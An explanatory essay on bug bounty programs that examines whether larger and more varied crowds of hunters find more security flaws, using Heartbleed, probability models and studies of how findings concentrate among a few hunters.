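# Crowd size, researcher diversity and diminishing returns in bug bounty findings

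## What is a bug bounty, and what does “all bugs are shallow” claim?

A bug bounty program is an organization's standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of security flaws in systems it names. These outsiders, known as hunters, are security researchers who choose what to search and for how long. Google, Facebook and Microsoft run their own programs. Many smaller organizations use a platform, a company such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd that hosts programs and connects them with hunters. Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, counted 212 programs on HackerOne and 99 on Bugcrowd in the winter of 2018–19.

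The usual argument for inviting strangers is that many people will notice what a few employees miss. Its slogan, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", comes from *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), an essay by the programmer and open-source advocate Eric Raymond. Raymond was writing about the volunteers who built the Linux operating system, not about bounties. Walshe and Simpson nevertheless cite him when they explain what a platform offers its customers. In *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*, published on Coding Horror, the programmer Jeff Atwood concluded that an organization can pay people to look for bugs if it cannot attract enough volunteers.

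### From report to payment

Suppose a hunter is viewing her invoice on a shop's website and notices that changing one digit in the web address brings up another customer's invoice. She first checks the program's rules, which list the systems in scope and the methods the shop permits. She is not authorized to probe anything outside that scope. Then she writes a report that explains where the flaw is, how to reproduce it and what an attacker could do with it.

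The report goes to triage, which means checking reports, rejecting false or repeated ones, and ranking the rest. An organization may use its own staff for this or pay the platform to manage the program. HackerOne's standard, as Walshe and Simpson describe it, gives an organization five days to respond and ten to triage. On average, organizations met the standard in 97% of their responses, but five met it less than 20% of the time.

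A report is valid if the organization accepts that it describes a real flaw within the program's scope. *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs*, by Hata, Guo and Babar, specifies that the flaw must be reproducible and fixable. The invoice report would be invalid if nobody at the shop could reproduce the flaw, if the invoice server was outside the scope, or if the other "customer" was a test account with invented data. It would be a duplicate if someone had already reported the same flaw. Hata and colleagues give the general rule that only the first valid report of a flaw earns a reward, so even a well-researched duplicate usually earns nothing.

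The payment for a valid report depends mostly on the severity of the flaw. Some organizations set a fixed severity for each type of flaw, while others use a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard formula that runs from 0 to 10. In the 3,000 most recent reports that HackerOne had disclosed, Walshe and Simpson found average payments of $7,924 for critical flaws, $2,610 for high, $786 for medium and $225 for low. Payments for individual critical reports ranged from $200 to $200,000. These figures cover only disclosed reports, which may differ from undisclosed ones.

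Valid reports also earn hunters reputation on the platform, which they need to be invited to private programs. Public programs are open to anyone, but private programs admit only invited hunters. The crowd in a private program is therefore both smaller and preselected for past success, so a difference in results between public and private programs could reflect either factor or both.

The first-reporter rule affects behavior as well as pay. Atwood points out that a hunter who is unsure whether she has found a real exploit cannot easily ask a colleague, because the colleague might submit it first. (He also complains that the money attracts many worthless reports.) The rule also affects the evidence. When two people find the same flaw independently, a list of rewarded reports credits only one of them, so a researcher who works from such lists sees less overlap between hunters than there was.

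Outsiders now also attack AI systems for prizes and bounties. AI red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system break its rules, to find weaknesses before others exploit them. A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce what its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests. Prompt injection means using instructions, typed in directly or hidden in material the system reads, to divert an AI system from its assigned task.

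### Raymond's claim in full

The line about eyeballs is the informal version of a more careful claim Raymond made in *Release Early, Release Often*: "Given a large enough beta-tester and co-developer base ..." This version covers "almost every" problem rather than all of them, and it depends on both beta-testers, who run unfinished software and notice problems, and co-developers, who can read the code and change it.

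Raymond first wrote that every problem "will be transparent to somebody". Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, objected that this treated finding a problem and understanding it as one job. In his experience, one person finds the problem and somebody else understands it, and he thought finding it was the bigger challenge. Raymond accepted the correction and named the principle Linus's Law.

Raymond argues that it works because each co-developer approaches a bug with a slightly different perspective and set of tools. Adding people raises the chance that one of them has the right tools for even the hardest bug, and to that person the bug is shallow. He compares this to the finding that the average opinion of many observers beats the opinion of one observer picked at random. The comparison is loose because an average depends on everyone's contribution, while only one person has to find a bug.

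He adds that debugging is easy to split among many people, because debuggers have to talk to a coordinating developer but hardly to each other. Duplicated work "almost never seems to be an issue in the Linux world", partly because Torvalds released new versions often, at times more than once a day, so fixes reached everyone quickly.

A bounty changes much of this. The second hunter to find the invoice flaw cannot see the first hunter's report, so she may spend a week on a flaw the shop already knows about. Hunters who test a company's website also usually have no access to its source code, which makes them testers rather than co-developers. This matters because, as Raymond (2002) observed in a section of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* written three years after the original paper, users who do not know the source code tend to report only surface symptoms. A good hunter does much better than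 an ordinary user, but she mainly takes on the finding, which Torvalds called the "bigger challenge", while the organization does most of the understanding and all of the fixing. Bounty records can therefore test the part of Raymond's claim about finding bugs, but they provide little evidence on whether the fix will be obvious to someone.

### Three claims in one sentence

People who quote the slogan may mean any of three things, and the evidence could support one of them and sink another.

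The most modest claim is that more people find more bugs. Raymond quotes the software engineer Frederick Brooks making this point, and researchers have since tested it on HackerOne's records. A flat number of distinct valid reports as programs gained hunters would count against this claim, if the software, the rewards and the age of the program were held equal. The claim is compatible with diminishing returns, where each additional hunter, hour or dollar yields fewer new flaws than the one before. Crowd size should mean the number of people searching, but many studies can count only those who had a report accepted. These studies miss hunters who searched and found nothing, and everyone they do count has found at least one bug by definition, so more "hunters" will go with more bugs almost automatically.

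A separate claim is that different people find different bugs. A larger crowd finding more bugs is not enough to show this, because ten hunters with identical skills might find more than one hunter would just by putting in ten times the hours. A test has to hold total effort fixed and check whether a mixed group finds flaws that a uniform group misses. The claim would be weaker if newcomers to a program reported almost nothing but duplicates, or if one veteran working the crowd's total hours found the same bugs as the crowd. Supporting evidence would be a new-entrant effect, meaning that people new to a program add findings beyond those its existing hunters would make. High concentration, where the most productive hunters account for a large share of all valid findings, would not settle the question, because occasional participants may still find flaws that those hunters miss.

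The slogan can also be read literally, as claiming that enough people will find nearly all bugs. Finding serious, long-standing flaws in software that many qualified people had already searched for years would count against this claim. But Raymond doesn't say how many people are enough, so a defender can always explain a missed bug by saying that too few people looked. The claim is testable only if someone specifies in advance how many searchers are needed, and of what kind.

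Raymond's evidence for the strong claim was that Linux worked. He argued that if his law were false, a system that complex, modified by that many people, should at some point have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. This is reasonable evidence about bugs that crash computers but poor evidence about security flaws, which can cause no problems for years until an attacker exploits them.

### Heartbleed

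The standard counterexample, Heartbleed, was a flaw of that sort. It was in OpenSSL, free software that encrypts traffic between browsers and a large share of the world's websites. One function failed to check the length stated in incoming "heartbeat" messages, so an attacker who stated a false length could read parts of the server's memory, which might hold passwords or encryption keys. According to Business Standard's *Heartbleed highlights a contradiction in the web*, the faulty code arrived in a graduate student's update on New Year's Eve 2011 and was released three months later. It stayed in the software for two years and, according to Atwood, affected about 18% of all websites that used encrypted connections.

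Anyone could have read that code. When a reporter put this to Raymond in April 2014, he replied that in this case "there weren't any eyeballs". OpenSSL's staffing largely supports him. Business Standard reported that the project had one full-time developer, three core volunteers and about $2,000 a year in donations. The Register (2014) put the code at 429,699 lines and quoted Robin Seggelmann, who wrote the faulty update, as saying that despite the many users "there are very few who actively participate in the project".

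So Heartbleed does not refute the formal version of Raymond's claim, because its condition about co-developers was plainly not met. But if millions of users do not count as eyeballs, nobody can infer from a program's popularity that its bugs are shallow, and that inference made the slogan attractive.

The full-time developer did vet the update but missed the flaw. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, adds that many automated tools routinely examined OpenSSL, but several leading commercial ones could not have caught the flaw in their normal configuration because the code was too convoluted for the shortcuts they rely on. One lesser-known tool, CQual++, reportedly did catch it, although the only evidence is an anonymous report made after the flaw was public. More tools with the same limitation would not have helped, so on this point Heartbleed is better evidence for variety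 among searchers than for their number.

The flaw went unreported for two years, and then two teams using different methods found it twelve days apart. Wheeler relates that Neel Mehta's team at Google found it on March 21, 2014 while reviewing source code, and that engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it on April 2 with a new extension to a fuzzing tool, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input. In a bounty program, Codenomicon's report would have been a duplicate. The Internet Bug Bounty, an initiative that Microsoft and Facebook had created, paid Mehta $15,000.

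### Why a count of bugs does not reveal how many remain

The number of flaws a bug bounty program has paid for doesn't show how many remain, because it depends on how hard people searched as well as on how many flaws there were to find. Reports often bunch in the first weeks after a program opens, a pattern called front-loading. When reports thin out afterwards, the flaws may be running out, the hunters may have gone elsewhere, or those who stayed may be repeating methods that no longer turn up anything new. Meanwhile, the organization keeps adding code with new flaws in it.

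Realistic amounts of testing also can't show that a program has no bugs. Wheeler gives the example of a trivial program that adds two 64-bit numbers. It has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, and a fast processor would need about 13.5 sextillion years to try them all.

Overlap between searchers gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose two hunters work independently, one finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 20 flaws are on both lists. The second hunter has found half of the first one's flaws. If her 30 are also half of all the flaws, there are 60 in total. The two lists together contain 50, so about ten remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. But the estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, and they are not. Both hunters find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of what remains too low. The method also needs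 a record of duplicates, which lists of rewarded reports leave out.

The number of flaws in a program can be estimated more firmly in hindsight. *Bug finding is slow in spite of many eyeballs* reviews the 30 security flaws logged over 16 years, up to 2014, by curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. On average, a flaw stayed in the code for 2,100 days and about 30 releases before it was fixed, though curl's lead developer judged them all "pretty obvious once you spot them". Thirty flaws at 2,100 days each make 63,000 flaw-days, and 16 years contain about 5,840 days, so curl's public code contained about eleven of these flaws on an average day. This is a minimum, because it leaves out flaws that nobody had found by 2014.

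## Why would another hunter find a bug that the others missed?

A tester finds a bug only by doing something that triggers it, and different people do different things to a program. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software*, Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) assume that each bug affects a fixed share of the tests that people run. A bug that affects a share E of all tests then goes unfound after t random tests with probability e<sup>−Et</sup>. After 500 tests, a bug that affects one test in 100 has less than a 1% chance of remaining unfound, while a bug that affects one test in 10,000 has a 95% chance.

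Testing therefore removes the conspicuous bugs quickly and leaves the obscure ones. For a large program with bugs of every degree of obscurity, Brady and colleagues derived that the failure rate after t tests is roughly k/t, for some constant k. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many tests. E. N. Adams had already measured this pattern in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. The number of bugs removed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, so going from 10,000 tests to 100,000 removes about as many bugs as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

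Testers tend to stay close to what they know. Suppose a team runs 1,000 tests on one tenth of a program. That tenth becomes as reliable as if the team had spread 10,000 random tests over the whole program, while the other nine tenths stay unchanged. The team sees failures become rare, but it can infer almost nothing from this about how the program will behave for customers who use it differently. Brady and colleagues add, from their experience of software development, that when a "tested" program goes to another tester, several important bugs often turn up quite quickly. They give no figures, but their theory predicts this. Under what they call a version of Murphy's law, debugging removes only as many bugs as it must for the program to pass the tests people actually ran, and leaves those outside the focus of the tests.

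In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) apply the theory to bounties. They treat each hunter as a new environment for the software, because her skills and mindset shape what she tries. She soon finds the bugs that this environment exposes, and she can't easily change how she thinks. In the web shop, the hunter who changes digits in addresses may never think of ordering minus one pair of shoes to see whether the shop pays her, but someone who has worked on payment systems might try that in the first hour.

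Brady and colleagues advise the testers on a professional team to work in parallel rather than one after another, because each will then find bugs more often. This advice applies poorly to bounty programs, where some of those extra finds would be duplicates.

### How many different bugs a crowd should find

A formula makes the argument exact. Let p<sub>ij</sub> be the chance that hunter i finds bug j, so that she misses it with probability 1 − p<sub>ij</sub>. If the hunters search independently, the chance that all of them miss the bug is the product of their individual chances of missing it. One minus that product is the chance that at least one of them finds it. Adding this up over all the bugs gives the number of different bugs the crowd should find on average:

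Expected distinct findings = Σ<sub>j</sub> [1 − Π<sub>i</sub> (1 − p<sub>ij</sub>)]

If two hunters each independently have a 50% chance of finding the invoice flaw, both miss it a quarter of the time, so the shop has a 75% chance of hearing about it. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) multiplies the chances of missing in the same way for searchers of unequal skill who are all looking for one hidden object.

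Returns diminish because a given hunter adds less the later she joins. She raises the chance that a bug is found by her own chance of finding it multiplied by the chance that everyone before her missed it. The chance that everyone missed it can only shrink as the crowd grows. The tenth hunter may still add more than the ninth if she knows how to look for something nobody else has tried to find.

In an invented example, a program has 100 bugs, of which 60 are of familiar types that most hunters learn about and 40 are of unfamiliar types. The table compares what different crowds would find, on average, if each were the only crowd searching the program.

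| Crowd | Chance of finding each familiar bug | Chance of finding each unfamiliar bug | Total finds, repeats included | Different bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 similar experts | 0.5 | 0.01 | 152 | 60 (58 familiar, 2 unfamiliar) |
| 100 all-round novices | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 63 (38 familiar, 25 unfamiliar) |
| 100 narrow novices | 0.016 | 0 | 96 | 48 (all familiar) |

An expert working alone would find about 30 bugs, and an all-round novice working alone would find one. But five experts together would find nearly all the familiar bugs and very few of the unfamiliar ones, so a sixth expert would add only about 1.3 bugs. That is still more than the one bug a novice would find alone, and over three times the 0.4 she would add after the five experts. One more expert is therefore still a better recruit than one more novice, and the novices come out ahead only because there are a hundred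 of them.

Adding the 100 all-round novices to the five experts raises the total from 60 bugs to about 85. Adding 100 more experts instead raises it to about 86, because experts are no better than novices at finding the kind of bug that is left. An organization that already has a few good people may therefore gain almost as much from a cheap crowd as from an expensive one, provided the cheap crowd can find the unfamiliar bugs at all.

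The narrow novices share a blind spot, so no number of them will ever find more than 60 bugs. Each finds 0.96 bugs on average, nearly the same as an all-round novice, but together they find 48, compared with 63 for the all-round novices. The same problem could affect many copies of one AI model as easily as a class of students who took the same course. Using the narrow novices' average chance of 0.0096 per bug in the formula for every bug would hide this, because it gives an expected total of 62. *The Power of Diversity over Large Solution Spaces* reports a similar result in its abstract for teams facing one hard problem: even a team of arbitrary size may fail if its members are not creative enough.

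### Luck, variety and independence

The all-round novices are identical, each with a 1% chance of finding any given bug, but they still find different bugs purely by luck. So a bounty record in which different people found different bugs does not prove that they think differently.

Differences between hunters can increase the number of bugs they find together, beyond the effect of luck. If two hunters each have a 50% chance of finding the invoice flaw and a 50% chance of finding the minus-one-pair-of-shoes flaw, they find 1.5 flaws between them on average. Suppose instead that one has a 90% chance of finding the invoice flaw and a 10% chance of finding the shoe flaw, and the other has the reverse. Each would still find one flaw on average alone, but together they would find 1.82. In larger crowds too, if the average chance of finding each bug stays fixed, hunters who differ find at least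 as many bugs on average as hunters who are all alike.

All of these figures assume that hunters are independent, meaning that whether one hunter finds a bug does not change the chance that another does. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) also assumes that the bugs are independent of one another, but the average does not require this. Hunters who run the same scanner or read the same tutorials are not independent. In the extreme case, 100 novices who relied entirely on one tool that detects 1% of bugs would find one bug and submit 99 duplicates of it. Hunters who deliberately search different areas would overlap less than the formula implies. Measuring how far a real crowd departs from independence, and in which direction, requires a record of duplicates.

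### Can a varied group beat a group of the best?

Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) that a team picked at random from a large pool of capable problem solvers can beat a team of the pool's best individual performers, because the best performers in a large pool tend to resemble one another. By diversity they meant differences in how people picture a problem and try to solve it. As the University of Michigan noted in *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, this need not mean differences in race, gender or age.

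The problem solvers in their theorem are search routines. Each routine starts from any one of a finite set of solutions and returns one that is at least as good. Exactly one solution is best. Every routine sometimes stops short of it, but another routine in the pool can always improve on the solution where the first one stopped. Rerunning a routine from its own stopping point returns the same solution, and one routine has a higher average score than all the rest. Under these assumptions, and with a large enough pool, a randomly chosen team outperforms a team of the best individual routines.

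In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson explained the proof with dice. Each face of a die stands for one of six routines, and number 1 is the best. A team drawn from 50 rolls will almost certainly include all six routines. A team made of the best 50 from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly be 50 copies of number 1. That team gets stuck wherever number 1 gets stuck, while the random team always reaches the best solution because some member can always improve on the current one.

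As Thompson says, the theorem stated this way is little more than a restatement of its assumptions. A team that includes every routine, including the best one, does better than a team of identical copies. This has no bearing on an employer choosing among real applicants, because she can't hire 50 clones of one of them. The theorem was also false as first stated, because it allowed two solutions to tie in value, so a routine could move from one to the other without improving anything. Thompson built a counterexample with just four solutions, but the theorem holds if ties are ruled out.

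Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which needs no clones. It uses 2,000 points in a circle, each with a value. A routine consists of three different step sizes between 1 and 20, in a set order, and moves ahead whenever one of its steps leads to a higher value. There are 6,840 such routines. Ten picked at random did better together than the ten best, and Thompson got the same result when she repeated the experiment. She attributes the result to randomness, which often improves algorithms, rather than to diversity. To check, she scored each group's diversity by comparing its routines position by position, and found that groups with the highest possible score did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

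That check is weaker than it looks. Under her score, which comes from the original paper, the routines (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different although they use the same three steps. A group can reach the maximum score with only ten of the 20 step sizes. She also doesn't explain how she chose her groups. A simpler measure is the number of different step sizes a group uses. In the one run for which she lists routines, her ten best use ten step sizes between them, and three of the ten consist of the same steps (6, 10 and 17) in different orders. Her sample of ten random routines uses 19. This fits the original explanation that top performers duplicate one another, although one run can't establish it.

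Later work has not restored the general claim, which Page once described as true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true". A replication in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. Much depends on the problem, and the group of best performers tends to win when neighboring solutions have similar values instead of the random ones in the simulation. A more modest claim survives in *Optimal team composition for tool‐based problem solving* (2019), which argues that ability is a poor guide to what a person will add, because the group may already have her tools. The best recruit is whoever is most likely to apply an effective tool that is new to the group, as the sixth expert in the invented example shows.

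The theorem only partly applies to bug hunting. Its assumption that nobody finds everything holds for hunters. Its assumption that somebody in the pool can always make progress is doubtful, because for bug hunting that nearly means assuming that all bugs are shallow. Its assumption that a copy of the same person adds nothing fails, because a second hunter with identical skills will find some of the bugs that the first missed by bad luck. Real teams of similar experts should therefore do better than the theorem's identical copies.

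Bounty hunters also don't cooperate like the routines in *The Logic of Diversity*, which take turns, each starting where the last one stopped. The first-reporter rule discourages hunters from sharing half-finished work, which removes much of what Page thought made diversity valuable. In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the benefit of diversity in problem solving to combinations of tools that achieve more together than separately, not to "portfolio effects". But a crowd of independent hunters is a portfolio, in which one hunter's presence never increases what another contributes. For the same reason, Maillart and colleagues go too far when they call hunters complements rather than substitutes. Hunters with different skills are poor substitutes for each other, which is enough to justify inviting more of them.

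### What rivals do to effort

The formula treats each hunter's chance of success as fixed, no matter how many others take part. In practice, a hunter who expects a thousand rivals expects one of them to find the bug first, so she may decide not to search.

Gersbach and colleagues model this decision. An organization invites n people to look for one flaw. Each of them knows what searching would cost her in time and trouble, and decides whether to search. Anyone who searches has the same chance q of finding the flaw, and if several people find it, one of them, picked at random, gets the whole prize. The random pick does the job of a race to report. A person will search only if her cost is below a threshold, which equals the prize multiplied by her chance of winning it. If F is the share of people whose costs fall below the threshold, her chance of winning is

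[1 − (1 − qF)<sup>n</sup>] / nF

or the chance that anybody finds the flaw, divided by the average number of people searching. Every extra invitation lowers the threshold.

Inviting more people can even make it less likely that anyone finds the flaw. In one example, most people have high search costs, and anyone who searches is certain to succeed. Somebody finds the flaw 31.1% of the time with two people invited, 29.2% with four and 29.9% with six. The drop is small, and the authors chose the numbers to produce it. They also prove that, under a mild condition on costs, the effect disappears when the flaw is hard enough to find, because a hunter then has less reason to worry about her rivals. Hard flaws are presumably the main reason to invite a crowd, so this is a weak argument against large crowds.

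Their more important result is that the chance of finding a flaw can stay well below 100% however many people are invited. Suppose that the cost of searching is equally likely to be any amount between 0.25 and 1.25 times the prize, and that each searcher has a 50% chance of success. Then somebody finds the flaw 48% of the time with 10 people invited, 74% with 100 and 79% with 1,000. The chance never rises above 80%, because only about three people search on average, even in a very large crowd. If costs instead range from zero to the full prize, the chance is already over 99% with 100 people invited. The ceiling therefore depends on whether the crowd includes people who would search for very little money, because they enjoy it or want the reputation.

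In the invented example, the 100 all-round novices find 63 bugs only if all of them search. If each searches with probability one half, they find 39.

The model has a single flaw and a yes-or-no decision, but a real hunter can also respond to rivals by looking where they don't. Suppose every bug in the invented example pays the same, and one finder picked at random gets the money. A lone expert can expect to earn 50 times as much from a familiar bug as from an unfamiliar one. With five experts competing, the ratio falls to about 20, and with 100 it falls below 2. So a hunter in a large crowd has good reason to learn something unusual. Maillart and colleagues also expect competition to strengthen the incentive to specialize. If they are right, a large crowd discourages some hunters but makes the remaining ones more varied, and nobody can tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

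In the contest model, giving the whole prize to one finder attracts more searchers than splitting the same budget among several, so it gives the best chance that somebody finds the flaw. This supports the first-reporter rule, although the rule is hard on people who submit duplicates. Adding a paid expert is riskier because her presence discourages the other searchers. Gersbach and colleagues show that if she isn't good enough relative to the crowd, adding her can make the flaw less likely to be found.

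An organization could also counter the discouragement by planting a bug. In *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, Gersbach and colleagues propose making this bug easy to find and giving it its own reward, so that more people think the search is worth starting. One is enough, because its only purpose is to attract searchers, and spending the whole budget for artificial bugs on the easiest one attracts the most. They find it most useful when the organization places a high value on finding real bugs or has a small budget. However, their model assumes that everyone who searches is looking for every bug at once. A hunter who could look for only the planted bug would collect its reward without finding any real ones.

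## How concentrated are the findings among a few hunters?

Most hunters who earn any bounties earn only one, and a minority earn most of the rest. Hata and colleagues made the broadest count, using the public halls of fame of 82 programs up to August 2015. They matched more than 6,400 names and accounts by hand to 2,504 people. About 60% of them had earned only one bounty, and 67% had earned bounties in only one program. The top 20%, about 500 people, had earned 64% of all the bounties. On average, people in this group had therefore earned about seven times as many bounties as the others.

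These percentages are shares of rewarded reports, not of dollars paid. They may understate the concentration because some programs published only a list of names for each year or other period, so a hunter with thirty reports in one period counted only once.

Another common figure is that the top 7% of hunters make nearly 40% of valid submissions. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) quotes it in a discussion of HackerOne, but the underlying data cover only 61 HackerOne programs, over 23 months, and also include Facebook's own program, over 45 months. The figure comes from *Fixing a Hole*, a book chapter by Ryan Ellis and colleagues. *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), a critical review of the chapter by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, gives the counts. Across both datasets, the 7% of participants with ten or more bugs received 1,622 bounties (39%), and the other 93% received 2,523.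 Ellis and colleagues could not match Facebook's participants to HackerOne's, so anyone active in both counts as two people.

Bounties alone don't cause this inequality. *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?* (Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues, 2021) traced who had reported 4,756 known security flaws in four open-source projects, where most reports earned no bounty. The paper measured concentration with the (1 − p)/p law, by finding the fraction p of reporters who made a fraction 1 − p of the reports. A result of 78/22 means that 22% of reporters made 78% of reports, and perfect equality would give 50/50. The reporters include 133 teams and organizations. One of these, iDefense, was a bounty program and probably stands for many people, which makes the reports look more concentrated than they were.

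The most extreme inequality is on Open Bug Bounty, a volunteer platform that passes on reports of website flaws but doesn't pay for them. In *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities*, Ruohonen and Allodi (2018) counted 158,794 flaws reported by 703 hunters between 2015 and late 2017. The median hunter reported ten, and the most productive reported more than 23,000.

| Records | Most productive reporters | Their share of findings |
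|---|---|---|
| 82 bounty programs (Hata and colleagues) | Top 20% | 64% |
| 61 HackerOne programs and Facebook (Trail of Bits) | Top 7% | 39% |
| Mozilla (Alexopoulos and colleagues) | Top 22% | 78% |
| Linux kernel (same study) | Top 28% | 72% |
| PHP (same study) | Top 30% | 70% |
| Apache web server (same study) | Top 41% | 59% |
| Open Bug Bounty (Ruohonen and Allodi) | One person of 703 | Over 14% |

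Differences between the rows are hard to interpret. *Productivity and patterns of activity in bug bounty programs* (Luna, Allodi and Cremonini, 2019) warns that comparing programs can mislead unless their researchers and incentives are comparable. The records are also old. The latest ends in January 2021, before hunters had capable AI models to help them search. Those models could have widened or narrowed the gap between hunters.

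### What a power law predicts

Researchers often describe counts like these with a power law, in which the share of people with more than x findings is proportional to x<sup>−α</sup>. The larger the tail exponent α, the faster the share falls as x rises. Maillart and colleagues estimated α at 1.63 for hunters within individual bounty programs. At that value, doubling x cuts the number of hunters above it to about a third. If 100 hunters have more than 10 findings each, about 32 have more than 20, ten have more than 40 and two have more than 100.

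If the law holds for everyone, the most productive fraction q of hunters has this share of the findings:

Share of findings = q<sup>1 − 1/α</sup>

If the smallest possible count is one and α = 1.63, a hunter needs more than 2.68 findings to be in the top fifth. Under a power law, hunters above any threshold average α/(α − 1) times that threshold, or 2.59 times here. The top fifth therefore average 6.94 findings, compared with 2.59 for all hunters, and hold about 54% of the total (0.2 × 6.94 / 2.59). By the same calculation, the top 7% hold about 36%.

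The observed shares are 64% and 39%, so real findings were somewhat more concentrated than the formula predicts. But the exponent describes counts within one program, while the observed shares combine many programs. Someone with five findings in each of four programs counts as four hunters with five findings each in the program-level data, but as one hunter with twenty findings in a combined list. This may have mattered a good deal, since Trail of Bits notes that the top 1% in the data from Ellis and colleagues submitted bugs to nearly five programs on average. With an exponent below 2, the shares in a real sample can also depend heavily on one or two people. The comparison therefore shows that the figures are of similar size, but it can't test the law.

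A power law may not be the right curve. Ruohonen and Allodi found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the counts form a bell curve, fitted the Open Bug Bounty data slightly better. Among the open-source projects, a pure power law fitted Linux, PHP and Apache well, but Mozilla had fewer extremely prolific reporters than it would under a pure power law. The shares in the table don't depend on which curve is correct.

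### Specialists, generalists and occasional hunters

Hata and colleagues also asked how hunters divide their work. They used archetypal analysis, a method that describes each person as a mixture of a few extreme types, and settled on three:

- Less active contributors have a few bounties, usually from large companies such as Yahoo, AT&T or Facebook.
- Project-specific contributors work on Chromium (the open-source basis of Google's browser) and Mozilla, and sometimes on GitHub.
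- Non-specific contributors work on many programs, but not on Chromium or Mozilla.

Most people were close to the less active type, and most of the active ones were non-specific. But the analysis covered only the 826 people who had earned bounties in more than one program, so it left out the purest specialists, who had worked for only one.

To find out why the active types behaved differently, the researchers looked for public email addresses, found nine and received seven replies. Non-specific contributors spent at most six hours finding and reporting a bug, while project-specific ones mostly spent between a day and a week. Two project-specific contributors later explained that they worked only several hours a week but kept their computers running all the time, so the difference may partly reflect machine time. Seven replies are too few to support much, and the paper's text counts three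 project-specific and four non-specific respondents, while the answers in its table add up to four project-specific and three non-specific.

Larger records give better evidence of specialization. Only 83 of the more than 2,000 reporters in the open-source study had found flaws in two or more of the four projects. Alexopoulos and colleagues also sorted the most prolific reporters' findings into six broad categories of flaw. Of the 49 people or teams with more than 20 Mozilla reports, 21 had a mix of flaws that was unusual for the project and more than half their reports in one category. The same was true of 13 out of 18 for Linux. *Making Markets for Information Security* (Wachs, 2022) found that hunters on HackerOne specialized more in particular firms over time.

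The hunters at the top of a list may be very good at finding one kind of flaw in one company's software. A program that kept only its most prolific hunters could miss whole categories of bugs, even if it still received most of its reports.

### Does a high count show skill?

Trail of Bits takes the concentration to mean that "only an elite few are getting the work done", and asks why a company wouldn't just hire those few as consultants. It is a consultancy itself, so it has an interest in the answer. The argument works if the leaders found more bugs because they were more skilled, but luck and differences in hours worked can also produce unequal counts.

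If identical hunters each earned one bounty on average, purely by chance, about 37% would earn nothing and never appear in a hall of fame. Of the rest, 58% would have exactly one bounty, close to the 60% in the real data. So a large number of one-time hunters doesn't show that most hunters are bad at the work. But luck can't explain the top of the list. By chance alone, the luckiest fifth of listed hunters would hold only 36% of the bounties, and almost nobody would have more than five. In the HackerOne data from Ellis and colleagues, the six most productive participants averaged 27.

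Different working hours could explain those large counts. Suppose that all hunters are equally skilled, but one in twenty works twenty times as many hours as each of the others. The top fifth of the hunters who appear in the hall of fame would then hold about 65% of the bounties, almost exactly the share that Hata and colleagues observed. Readers can't tell from a hall of fame whether a few hunters work twenty times as much or are twenty times as good, and the same is true of a leaderboard of AI red-teamers that doesn't record hours.

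Real hunters probably differ this much in hours. The six leaders on HackerOne each found just over one bug a month and earned an average of $16,544 a year, so Trail of Bits suspects they were security professionals who hunted bugs as a side job. If so, anyone who hunted full time could have found more bugs than they did without being more skilled. The review also suggests that some top accounts may belong to teams.

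Tools can create much larger differences. Almost all the flaws on Open Bug Bounty were cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker plant code on a website that runs in other visitors' browsers. Ruohonen and Allodi argue that hunters must have used automated scanners, because they found too many flaws to have inspected websites manually. A scanner that finds one such flaw can find thousands, because it can search the whole web. In line with this, the most productive hunters reported nearly all the flaws in sites too obscure to have a popularity ranking. Building a good scanner takes skill, but the 23,000 flaws credited to one hunter mostly reflect how many sites the scanner visited.

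Arriving early also raises a hunter's count, because of the first-reporter rule. If two equally skilled hunters find the same ten flaws in the web shop, but one started the day the program opened, she may be credited with all ten and the other with none. Duplicates are common enough for this to matter. In *The Simple Economics of an External Shock on a Crowdsourced Bug Bounty*, Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues (2022) used Bugcrowd's own records, which include duplicates. In the spring of 2019 and 2021, 36–37% of valid submissions earned money, compared with 16% in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic gave many more people time to search. They class the rest as duplicates, although their data also include some programs that never pay.

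Finally, counting reports gives every valid one equal weight. At the average HackerOne payments that Walshe and Simpson reported, one critical flaw earns as much as 35 minor ones, so a hunter with a single bounty may have contributed more than someone with twenty. In the data from Ellis and colleagues, the most prolific hunters also reported the most serious bugs, so ranking them by severity might not have changed the top of the list much. Data from Open Bug Bounty can't show whether the same is true there, because the platform accepts only two types of web flaw, which other programs usually rank near the bottom in severity.

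### Do the same people stay on top?

If luck explained the leaders' counts, they would not stay ahead for long. In the invented crowd of identical hunters, each would expect one bounty next year, however many she earned this year. If the same hunters stayed ahead year after year, that would rule out luck as the main explanation, but their lead could still come from consistently long hours or good tools rather than skill.

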